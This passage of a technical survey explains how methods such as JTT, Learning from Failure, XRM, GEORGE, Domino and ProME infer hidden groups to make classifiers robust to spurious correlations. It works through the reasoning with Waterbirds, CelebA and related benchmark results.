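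$$\beta_c + \beta_s(2\alpha - 1) \quad \text{where the cue agrees,} \qquad \beta_c - \beta_s(2\alpha - 1) \quad \text{where it misleads.}$$

On Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the second margin is negative when the background is more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the background matched the bird in only 75% of the images, the background would have to be more than twice as strong for the second margin to be negative.

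Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the same condition for very wide networks on simplified data. They prove that when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example during an initial period. The theorem doesn't give the length of this period, which a practitioner would need to know. They also fed a ResNet-50 the birds and the backgrounds of Waterbirds images separately as it trained, and its outputs for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds.

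### How Just Train Twice works

Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to stop the reference model inside this period. The procedure of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for $T$ passes through the data, then stop.
2. Collect the error set $E$, the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
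4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary ERM. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$. They also used the strongest parameter penalty they tried, so both the penalty and early stopping kept the reference model from fitting every image.

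The error set held 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it had about 257 images in total. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 100 gives a training set of $257 \times 100 + 4{,}538 \approx 30{,}200$ entries. Waterbirds on land account for $49 \times 100 + 7 = 4{,}907$ of these, which raises their share from 1.2% to about 16%. Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data, so we can estimate the other rows.

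| Group | Training images | In the error set, about | Share of training before | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the original training images but only 61% of the new entries, slightly worse than the 64% from calling every image a waterbird. The background now barely helps lower the training loss, even though four fifths of the error set lies outside the worst group.

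The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, with average accuracy in brackets. Liu and colleagues tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
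| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO on average, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Compared with ERM, it lowers average accuracy by 4.2 points across the four datasets and by 7.6 points on CelebA. Group DRO, which uses known groups, loses only 2.7 points on CelebA and achieves higher worst-group accuracy.

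### What the error set actually contains

The group counts only partly support the idea that the error set finds the examples where the cue misleads. More than half of the Waterbirds error set is waterbirds on water, whose background points to the right answer. About 85% of the CelebA error set is blond people, most of them women, for whom gender is not a misleading cue in the usual sense either. Waterbirds and blond people are the rarer classes in their datasets, and a weak model tends to miss the rarer class.

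CivilComments is the most extreme case. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while every non-toxic group is less than a tenth as common. The error set contains 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, so the reference model seems to have classified almost everything as non-toxic. If so, upweighting its mistakes is close to simple label balancing, which also matches Group DRO on this dataset. JTT achieves its best result relative to Group DRO on CivilComments, but that result is little evidence that JTT can find a spurious cue.

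On MultiNLI, the reference model's errors are hardly selective. The error set contains 67.1% of the worst group, but that group makes up only 2.2% of the set, which implies that the set contains roughly 30% of all training pairs. The chosen upweight factor of 6 raises the worst group's share of training only from about 1.0% to 1.7%, so it isn't surprising that the gain is smallest on this dataset.

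Yet the images from the rarer class are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the presence of these images in the set to label imbalance. Removing them may also hurt because, at an upweight factor of 100, about 71% of the remaining training entries would show a bird on the "wrong" background, which would reverse the correlation. In another test, they used the true group labels to upweight only the images that go against the cue. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, above ERM but well below JTT.

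Liu and colleagues then tested whether the particular images matter or only how many come from each group. They swapped each image in the Waterbirds error set for a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86%. This suggests that JTT benefits from the error set's group composition rather than from the particular images in it. But the test is weak for waterbirds on land, the group that matters most. The error set already contained 49 of the 56 images in that group, so any random 49 must include at least 42 of the originals, and the swap can have changed little.

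A second version of the test supports the same explanation. The replacements for the images that follow the cue came from the two majority groups combined, so most would have been landbirds on land instead of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy fell considerably.

The error set can include photographs that an attacker has planted as well as mislabelled ones, and upweighting amplifies both. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras (2025) found that methods that amplify presumed minority examples could raise an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

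### When to stop, and whether to look again

JTT's worst-group accuracy depends on when the reference model stops training. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 passes on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 but dropped on either side. A model stopped too early makes mistakes that are not yet specific to the misleading examples, while one stopped too late has memorised those examples, so they drop out of the error set.

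Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that, on Waterbirds, earlier ways of finding groups from training errors led to a worst-group accuracy of 79% with the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping. Finding the best stopping time requires a validation set with group labels.

Frequently recomputing the error set while the final model trains, in the hope of correcting a poor one, lowers worst-group accuracy, as the comparison with CVaR DRO showed. It also lowered average accuracy, which was 89.2% with a refresh every 10 passes and 93.1% with one every 50, so the other groups did not benefit. Liu and colleagues retuned all the settings for each schedule, so poor settings can't explain the difference. Recomputing is not harmful in itself, because a refresh every 50 passes did at least as well as the standard fixed set.

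### Learning from Failure: a deliberately biased model

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues published a year before JTT, handles the stopping problem differently. It is meant to keep the reference model biased throughout training. The method trains two networks side by side, only one of which should rely on the cue.

The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

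$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss multiplied by $p^q$. An example that the network already gets right keeps most of its influence, while one that it gets wrong loses most of it.

Liu and colleagues chose $q = 0.5$ for Waterbirds and CelebA. If the network gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.81 and 0.04, then under the usual loss the second image pulls about five times as hard on the network's output for the correct label (0.96 against 0.19). The new loss multiplies the first image's pull by 0.9 and the second's by 0.2, which makes them nearly equal. Because most images follow the cue, training then does little to make the network learn the exceptions. As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

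The second network trains with the usual loss, but weights each example by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose a landbird on land has losses of 0.05 and 0.45. Its weight is 0.1. A waterbird on land with losses of 2.7 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9. Unlike JTT, the method needs neither a cut between right and wrong nor an upweight factor.

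Nam and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST with correlations of different strengths. When 95% of the training images followed the colour pattern, the method raised accuracy on test images without the correlation from an ordinary network's 77.6% to 85.4%. When 99.5% followed it, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for Group DRO with known groups. They also built a dataset of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on rock walls, and tested on pictures of the same actions elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%, although the ordinary networks' scores varied by about six points between runs.

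The first network must be deliberately biased. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST, compared with 50.3% for standard training and 74.0% for the full method. An ordinary network that trains for long enough partly learns the digits, so its losses no longer separate the two kinds of image. JTT can use an ordinary loss only because it stops training the reference model early and penalises large parameters.

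Learning from Failure scored below JTT on all four standard datasets, by 8.7 points on Waterbirds and 10.5 on CivilComments. For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues' search yielded $q = 0.00001$, which left almost no deliberate bias. They suspect that updating the two networks in alternation makes training unstable. This would fit their refresh experiment, since the weights in Learning from Failure change at every step, but they did not test it directly. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) also criticises the weights, because they need stabilising measures that distort them, and proposes a replacement that doesn't need those measures.

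### XRM: mistakes on held-out examples

Both methods judge a model by its errors on the examples it trained on, so they can't distinguish an example the model has memorised from one it classifies using a pattern that generalises. Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), by Pezeshki and colleagues, avoids this by randomly splitting the training data in half and training one network on each half. Every training example is then new to one of the networks, so memorisation can't hide that network's errors on it.

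Holding out data is not enough by itself. An ordinary ERM model gets about 60% of the worst group right on new images, so two ordinary networks would leave many of the minority examples among the correctly classified ones. XRM therefore makes the networks worse on purpose. At each step it looks at the held-out prediction for every example and replaces the example's training label with the predicted class, with probability

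$$\left(p - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{k}{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes this is $2p - 1$. It is zero for a coin-flip prediction, which prevents the random mistakes of an untrained network from changing many labels.

Suppose a photograph of a waterbird on land is in the first network's half of the data, and the second network, which has never trained on it, classifies it as a landbird with a probability of 0.9. The first network will then train on that photograph as a landbird with a probability of 0.8. Training on the changed label makes the first network rely more on the background, and its confident mistakes then change labels in the other half. Pezeshki and colleagues describe this effect as an echo chamber. As it continues, the training labels increasingly match the background rather than the bird. On Waterbirds,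 nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups, and the number of changed labels levelled off during training, so early stopping was unnecessary.

Pezeshki and colleagues also use the number of changed labels to choose the settings. They take the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end of training, because each one marks a confident held-out mistake. They discard any pair that misclassifies a whole class. In a search over learning rates and penalties on Waterbirds, this rule led to a final worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and quite different settings did almost as well.

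Finally, XRM marks an example if either network misclassifies it. Combining this mark with the class label gives two groups per class, which Group DRO or another robust method can use. XRM applies the same rule to validation examples, so the final model can be tuned on discovered groups. JTT cannot produce group labels for its validation data, which is the larger of the two problems XRM addresses.

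| Group DRO, worst-group accuracy | With class labels only | With known groups | With XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |

XRM's groups are about as good as known groups in this comparison, and Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the held-out halves and the label changes are necessary for this result. However, the known-group baseline is weaker than it could be, since XRM falls short of Sagawa and colleagues' own Group DRO results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. XRM's average accuracy on MultiNLI is also lower, at 75.8%, compared with 80.6% for Group DRO with known groups and 82.1% for ERM.

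Discovered groups sometimes work better than supplied ones. A two-class version of Colored MNIST has two environments, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. Because colour predicts the same label in both, Group DRO trained on these environments scored only 10.1% when the correlation was reversed in testing. It scored 69.7% with XRM's groups, which separated out the digits whose colour disagreed with their label.

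These methods assume that the easier feature is the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on two datasets of coloured digits that look identical in training, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. When colour failed in testing, XRM followed by Group DRO scored 71% and ERM scored 37%. When shape failed, XRM scored 57% and ERM scored 85%. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to decide whether to distrust the easier feature.

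### Newer ways of using errors and training dynamics

Much of the later work follows Learning from Failure in making the reference model more biased than ordinary training would. One such method, listed in *NeuronTune* (2025), upweights the errors of a bias-amplified model. It gives each training example an extra adjustable term that absorbs what the network learns quickly. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, it reaches 89.1% on Waterbirds and 79.3% on CivilComments without any group labels, ahead of XRM on both, but only 80.1% on CelebA, nine points behind XRM. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which fine-tunes pretrained models, also alters the reference model and proves that this makes it more susceptible to spurious features. It then corrects for the sizes of the groups it infers, whereas JTT upweights individual errors.

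Fazla and Hashemi object to the use of one error or loss per example. A common bird on an unusual background can have a higher loss than an unusual bird on a common one, so the loss mixes two kinds of difficulty. They separate the two with a pair of models trained one after the other. After each pass through the data, the first model weights every example by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

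An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007, so the model learns mostly from the easiest examples.

The second model then trains with the logarithms of the first model's probabilities added to its own outputs. If the first model gives a waterbird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird, the correct label's score starts 2.9 below the wrong label's, and the second model has to make up the difference using something other than the background. If a landbird on land gets the same 95%, the correct label's score starts 2.9 above the wrong label's, and the second model has little left to learn from that image.

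The losses each model accumulates over training give one score for how difficult the background is and another for the bird. Fazla and Hashemi use the two scores to choose a small training set for ordinary ERM. They report that a tenth of the Waterbirds images, about 480, is enough to raise worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The final model can be a standard one, but the method requires training two others first.

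*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* uses a converged network instead of one from early in training. A converged network has memorised the minority images individually, and small changes to those images should easily change its predictions. The method therefore blurs each training image and checks whether the prediction changes. It changed for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water.

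JTT's error set contains more of the waterbirds on land than the blur test flags (49 against 39) and far fewer of the landbirds on water (about 69 against 130). It also includes about 136 waterbirds on water, compared with 37 for the blur test, so the blur test seems to depend less on which class is rare. The blur test makes its groups within each class and samples them equally, which gives the waterbirds on land about 13% of training, close to JTT's 16%. With true group labels, the same retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.8%, five points above the result with the blur test. The blur test needs no stopping time, but somebody still has to choose how strongly to blur, and the experiments used only one strength.

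## Finding groups by clustering a model's representations

The methods so far group examples by how badly a model does on them. Clustering methods instead use the model's representation of each example, which is the list of numbers that its final layer turns into a prediction. If one class contains several kinds of example, their representations may form separate clusters, which an algorithm can find even if nobody has specified how the kinds differ.

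### Hidden stratification

Hidden stratification occurs when a class contains unlabelled subclasses and the model does badly on some of them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known model for reading chest X-rays that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the common treatment, so the patients without one most need a diagnosis, but the label "collapsed lung" covers both groups.

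The drain is a spurious attribute, so this case has the same structure as Waterbirds. Even without a misleading cue, a model can do badly on a subclass that resembles another class. Sohoni and colleagues call this inherent hardness and distinguish it from imbalance, where ERM neglects a subclass because it is rare. Group labels can help with imbalance, but they can't remove inherent hardness.

Clustering can plausibly find such subclasses because a model's accuracy can differ between two subclasses of one class only if their representations are distributed differently. The network's final layer receives only the representation, so identical distributions would give equal accuracy.

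### GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues turn this idea into a method called GEORGE:

1. Train a reference model by ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take its representation of every training example and reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster each class separately.
4. Train a new model by Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
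5. Keep the version of this model that does best on its worst cluster in the validation data.

Standard clustering methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are often the clusters on which the model fails. Increasing the number of clusters finds them but also produces spurious ones, which make the worst-cluster accuracy unstable and too pessimistic. Sohoni and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They then split the clusters further to find small ones and filter out those that look spurious.

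The GEORGE experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, U-MNIST and ISIC. In U-MNIST, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five, and 95% of the eights are missing. ISIC contains skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant, and 48% of the benign ones contain a brightly coloured patch. The score for ISIC is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

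| Dataset | Worst subclass, ERM | Worst subclass, GEORGE | Overall, ERM | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| ISIC, lesions without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

GEORGE cut the error on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while Group DRO with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%. The difference is largest on CelebA, where Group DRO with true labels reached 89.3%.

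The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 22 percentage points, which is larger than any in the table. This figure comes from Waterbirds runs in which the final model was chosen using validation images in their natural proportions, where the minority groups are more common than in training. In those runs, GEORGE reached 83.3%, compared with 60.7% for ERM. Choosing the model by true worst-group validation accuracy gave GEORGE 83.8%, about three points below JTT's result with the same selection method.

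### What the clusters contain

Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that best matched each subclass on which ERM does badly. Each matching cluster reached the levels in the next table in at least 70% of runs, and in every run for Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Share of the matching cluster | Part of the subclass in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
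| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Digit 8 | 1% | 54% | 74% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

The clusters capture most of each subclass but also include many other images. For waterbirds on land, the cluster is about as selective as JTT's error set. Group DRO can use such a cluster because the cluster's weight still rises when its minority images have high losses, but most of the extra weight goes to ordinary waterbirds.

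Clustering the skin-lesion data revealed a subclass that Sohoni and colleagues had not set out to find. In 70% of runs, the benign lesions without a patch split into two clusters, one of which consisted mostly of lesions that doctors had sent for biopsy. The ERM model's AUROC was 0.957 over all images but only 0.875 on this subclass, so a clinic that set its decision threshold using the overall figure would miss more cancers than it expected in the difficult cases. Neither GEORGE nor Group DRO with true labels raised the score noticeably, which suggests that these lesions are inherently hard to classify.

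Worst-cluster accuracy can overestimate worst-group accuracy, because ordinary images in an impure cluster raise its average. For the ERM model, worst-cluster accuracy was 76.8% on Waterbirds and 56.7% on CelebA, while true worst-group accuracy was 63.3% and 40.3%. The worst-cluster figures are still much closer to the true values than the overall accuracies of 97.3% and 95.7%.

### When the subclasses do not separate

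If a model is more accurate on one subclass than another, their representations must differ, but they may not form separate clusters. Suppose that the representation is a single number, that each subclass follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model answers correctly when the number is above zero. If the common subclass has a mean of 2 and the rare one a mean of 0.5, the model is right on 97.7% of the common subclass and 69.1% of the rare one. Two such curves merge into a single peak whenever their means are less than two standard deviations apart, whatever their proportions. The means here are 1.5 apart, so an algorithm that identifies clusters by their separate peaks would find only one, despite the 29-point accuracy gap.

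The choice of representation made a large difference on CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from BiT, an image network pretrained on a large general collection, instead of the ERM model's own representation, the share of blond men in the matching cluster rose from 14% to 93%. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the result with true group labels, while overall accuracy fell to 91.5%. But on the other three datasets, the BiT embeddings gave worse results than the ERM representation. Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two, so a practitioner without group labels would not know which to use.

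### What the sample-complexity result assumes

Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, clustering costs nothing in the rate at which the model improves with more data. The proof uses soft groups. Instead of assigning an example to one subclass, it counts the example's loss towards subclass $c$ with the weight

$$w(x,c) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{subclass } c)}{p(x \mid \text{class containing } c)}$$

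Suppose a rare subclass makes up 5% of its class, and that at some point $x$ its density is 0.4 while the common subclass's density is 0.02. The density of the whole class at $x$ is $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.039$. An example at $x$ therefore gets a weight of $0.4/0.039 \approx 10.3$ in the rare subclass's average loss and $0.02/0.039 \approx 0.51$ in the common one's. Averaging the weighted losses over the class gives an unbiased estimate of each subclass's loss without subclass labels for the individual examples.

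The densities have to be estimated. The theorem assumes that each subclass follows its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space available to the algorithm, that the loss and the model don't change too abruptly, and that the model's parameters are bounded. The worst-subclass loss then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples, the same rate as with true subclass labels. In practice, GEORGE uses the feature space learned by the ERM model and assigns each example to a single cluster. The theorem therefore explains why good clusters would be enough, but it doesn't show that a network's representation will provide them.

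### Domino and slice discovery

Researchers in a related area try to show people where a model fails, whether or not the model is retrained. They call a group that shares some recognisable attribute a slice, and they call finding slices with low accuracy slice discovery. Unlike GEORGE, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes the representation from a separate network trained on paired inputs and text, such as CLIP for photographs, and includes the classifier's predictions in the clustering itself.

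Domino fits a mixture model with 25 components. Each component $S_j$ has a Gaussian distribution over embeddings $z$, a distribution over true labels $y$ and a distribution over predicted labels $\hat y$. The fit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues use $\gamma = 10$. Suppose a model classifies a landbird as a waterbird, and two components have equal shares of landbirds but assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 to the prediction "waterbird". At $\gamma = 1$ the prediction favours the second component by a factor of 8, and at $\gamma = 10$ by a factor of about a billion. Small differences in each of the embedding's 128 dimensions can multiply to a similar size, so this factor is less extreme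 than it looks. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending the loss to the embedding often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

Domino then ranks the components by how far their predicted labels differ from their true labels:

$$\sum_{c} \big| P(\hat y = c \mid S_j) - P(y = c \mid S_j) \big|$$

Because of this step, the method needs held-out data when a network fits its training set perfectly. If every prediction equals the true label, the label and prediction distributions are identical in every component, so the ranking can't distinguish between components. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore fit the mixture on validation data, where the network makes mistakes. GEORGE can cluster training examples because it uses only their representations. Domino's fitted slices can also be applied to new examples. AGRO, a method that trains an adversary to find groups, uses Domino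 to initialise its groups.

Domino describes a slice in words by averaging the slice's embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference.

### How well slice discovery works

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test contained a known slice of the data on which a trained model was at least ten points less accurate. Some slices were rare subclasses, some had unusually many wrong labels, and 706 came from a correlation between the label and another attribute. Their method, Domino, identified the slice in 36% of the tests, 12 points more than earlier methods. It ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 41% of the photograph tests built on a correlation.

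Clustering looks less useful for spurious correlations when the results are broken down by type of slice. On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, an average of 64% of the ten examples that Domino ranked highest belonged to the true slice, about twice the figure for GEORGE's clustering. But on photographs with correlation slices, a baseline that sorted examples by true and predicted label did better than Domino. XRM forms its groups similarly, using the class label and held-out mistakes. When a cue strongly misleads a model, the model's mistakes already identify most of the slice, so a more elaborate representation adds little.

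CLIP, a separate embedding, beat the classifier's own representation by nearly 15 points on average across all photograph tests with trained models, but by much less on correlation slices. A classifier has to encode a cue it relies on, but it may discard information about a subclass that its predictions don't use.

### Whether people can interpret the slices

These tests measure whether an algorithm recovers a slice that the researchers already know. In practice, a person has to look at the examples and work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student looked at 12 slices, each shown as 20 photographs of one object, and wrote down the kind of photograph on which the network seemed to fail. The slices came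 from Domino, another clustering method called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the network's errors.

Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on its photographs was at least 20 points below the accuracy for the object in general.

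| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's but led to fewer correct hypotheses. For individual slices from the two methods, coherence was also a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

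Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how the tools select examples. Suppose a network detects broccoli in 70% of all broccoli photographs, and also in 70 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza. The 30 failures on pizza are enough to fill a display of 20, and anyone who sees it will conclude that pizza is the problem. They would need to see the 70 successes as well to learn that the network does no worse on pizza than on broccoli photographs overall.

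People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. The study had few participants, and none were experts in the images' subject, so the exact percentages may not hold for radiologists, for example. But the results are still a good reason to check a description against new data before acting on it.

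### ROME: latent groups in tables of data

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixture idea to predicting a number from tabular data about people. Its method, ROME, infers groups from sensitive attributes such as sex, race and age, rather than by clustering a network's representation. ROME needs these attributes during training, but nobody has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

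The linear version, ROME-EM, gives each latent group its own regression line. It first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, based on their attributes and how well the group's line fits their outcome. It then refits the lines using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. Two people with similar attributes can therefore end up in different groups if the inputs relate to the outcome differently for them. Finally, it combines the lines into one predictor meant to do well across mixtures of the groups. In simulations with four true groups, the worst group's mean squared error was 32.59, compared with 36.56 for a single regression, an 11% reduction. On real data, the method sometimes failed to converge or gave all the groups similar lines.

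The neural version, ROME-MoE, fared better. A gating network uses the sensitive attributes to compute each person's weights over several expert networks, and the experts make predictions from the other features. One variant also gives the gating network those other features. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{avg}} + \alpha \max_j L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the weighted loss of latent group $j$ and $\alpha$ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The weighting has a weakness. The algorithm divides each group's weighted loss by the number of members rather than by their total weight, so if everybody belonged half to each of two groups, both group losses would be half the overall average. The gating network can therefore lower the worst-group term by blurring the groups.

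Li and colleagues measured the worst-group error on human-defined groups, such as combinations of sex and age range. The next table gives the better ROME variant for each dataset.

| Dataset | Plain network with sensitive attributes | Best baseline whose predictor excludes them | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades | 0.8184 | 0.8269 | 0.8127 |
| Violent crime rates | 0.0285 | 0.0298 | 0.0271 |
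| Income in census data | 0.0046 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

ROME reduces the error by about 2%, 9% and 11% on the three datasets compared with the baselines that exclude the sensitive attributes. But these attributes still influence ROME's predictions through the gating network, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. Compared with a plain network that uses the attributes directly, ROME's error is about 1% and 5% lower on the first two datasets and slightly higher on the third.

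### ProME: a median split in place of clusters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, return to image and text classifiers but replace clustering with a much simpler rule. They train a model briefly by ERM and compute a prototype $\mu$ for each class, the average representation of its training examples scaled to unit length. Each example then gets a margin, its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other's:

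$$s(x,y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the representation. A waterbird on land with a similarity of 0.3 to the waterbird prototype and 0.5 to the landbird prototype has a margin of −0.2. ProME splits the training data at the median margin into two environments of equal size. It then continues training with penalties that push the model towards similar losses in both environments and towards a classifier that suits both.

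Splitting the training set into equal halves isolates a rare group poorly. The Waterbirds training set contains only 240 images with misleading backgrounds, so even a perfect split would make them just 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report that such images make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the high-margin one. These figures can't describe the training set and probably describe test images, half of which have a misleading background. For the training set, Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which implies that about 96% of the misleading images fall in the low-margin half, where other images still heavily outnumber them.

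ProME's classifier predicts from the same two similarities that define the margin $s$. For two classes, its logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s/\tau})$, where $\tau$ is a fixed scale. This loss falls as the margin rises, so splitting at the median loss would give the same two halves. ProME therefore belongs as much with the methods that group by loss as with those that cluster representations.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, splitting by margin gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% and splitting by loss gave 81.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Taking the margins from a separate, frozen model gave 69.0%. All three versions reached similar accuracy, between 90.3% and 91.6%, after the researchers refitted the final layer on group-labelled validation data.

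ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments when it uses this refitting and compares saved models only after refitting. The best earlier method with the same access to group labels averages 83.9% in its published results. Most of the improvement comes from CivilComments, where ProME scores 78.7% against 71.7%. It is ahead by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds. Because the grouping made little difference on Waterbirds after refitting, the overall gain is weak evidence that prototype margins find better groups.

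## Finding groups with an adversary

Error sets, clusters and median splits all group examples by a rule chosen in advance. An adversary instead optimises the grouping itself. It is a second model or a set of adjustable numbers that changes the weights or groups to maximise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the result.

### Adversarial weights for single examples

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted to improve results for the worst-off group when privacy or legal rules keep attributes such as race and sex out of the data. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), weights single examples, as CVaR DRO does, but a second network has to compute the weights. The two networks train in alternation on

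$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

where $f_\phi$ is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1. If four examples have outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The constant 1 keeps every example in training, and dividing by the sum means that the adversary can't raise the loss just by scaling up all the weights.

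The restriction is meant to reduce the influence of noise. CVaR DRO can put its weight on any scattered set of mislabelled examples, but a simple adversary must give similar weights to similar examples, so it can only upweight whole regions of the data where the loss is high. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used.

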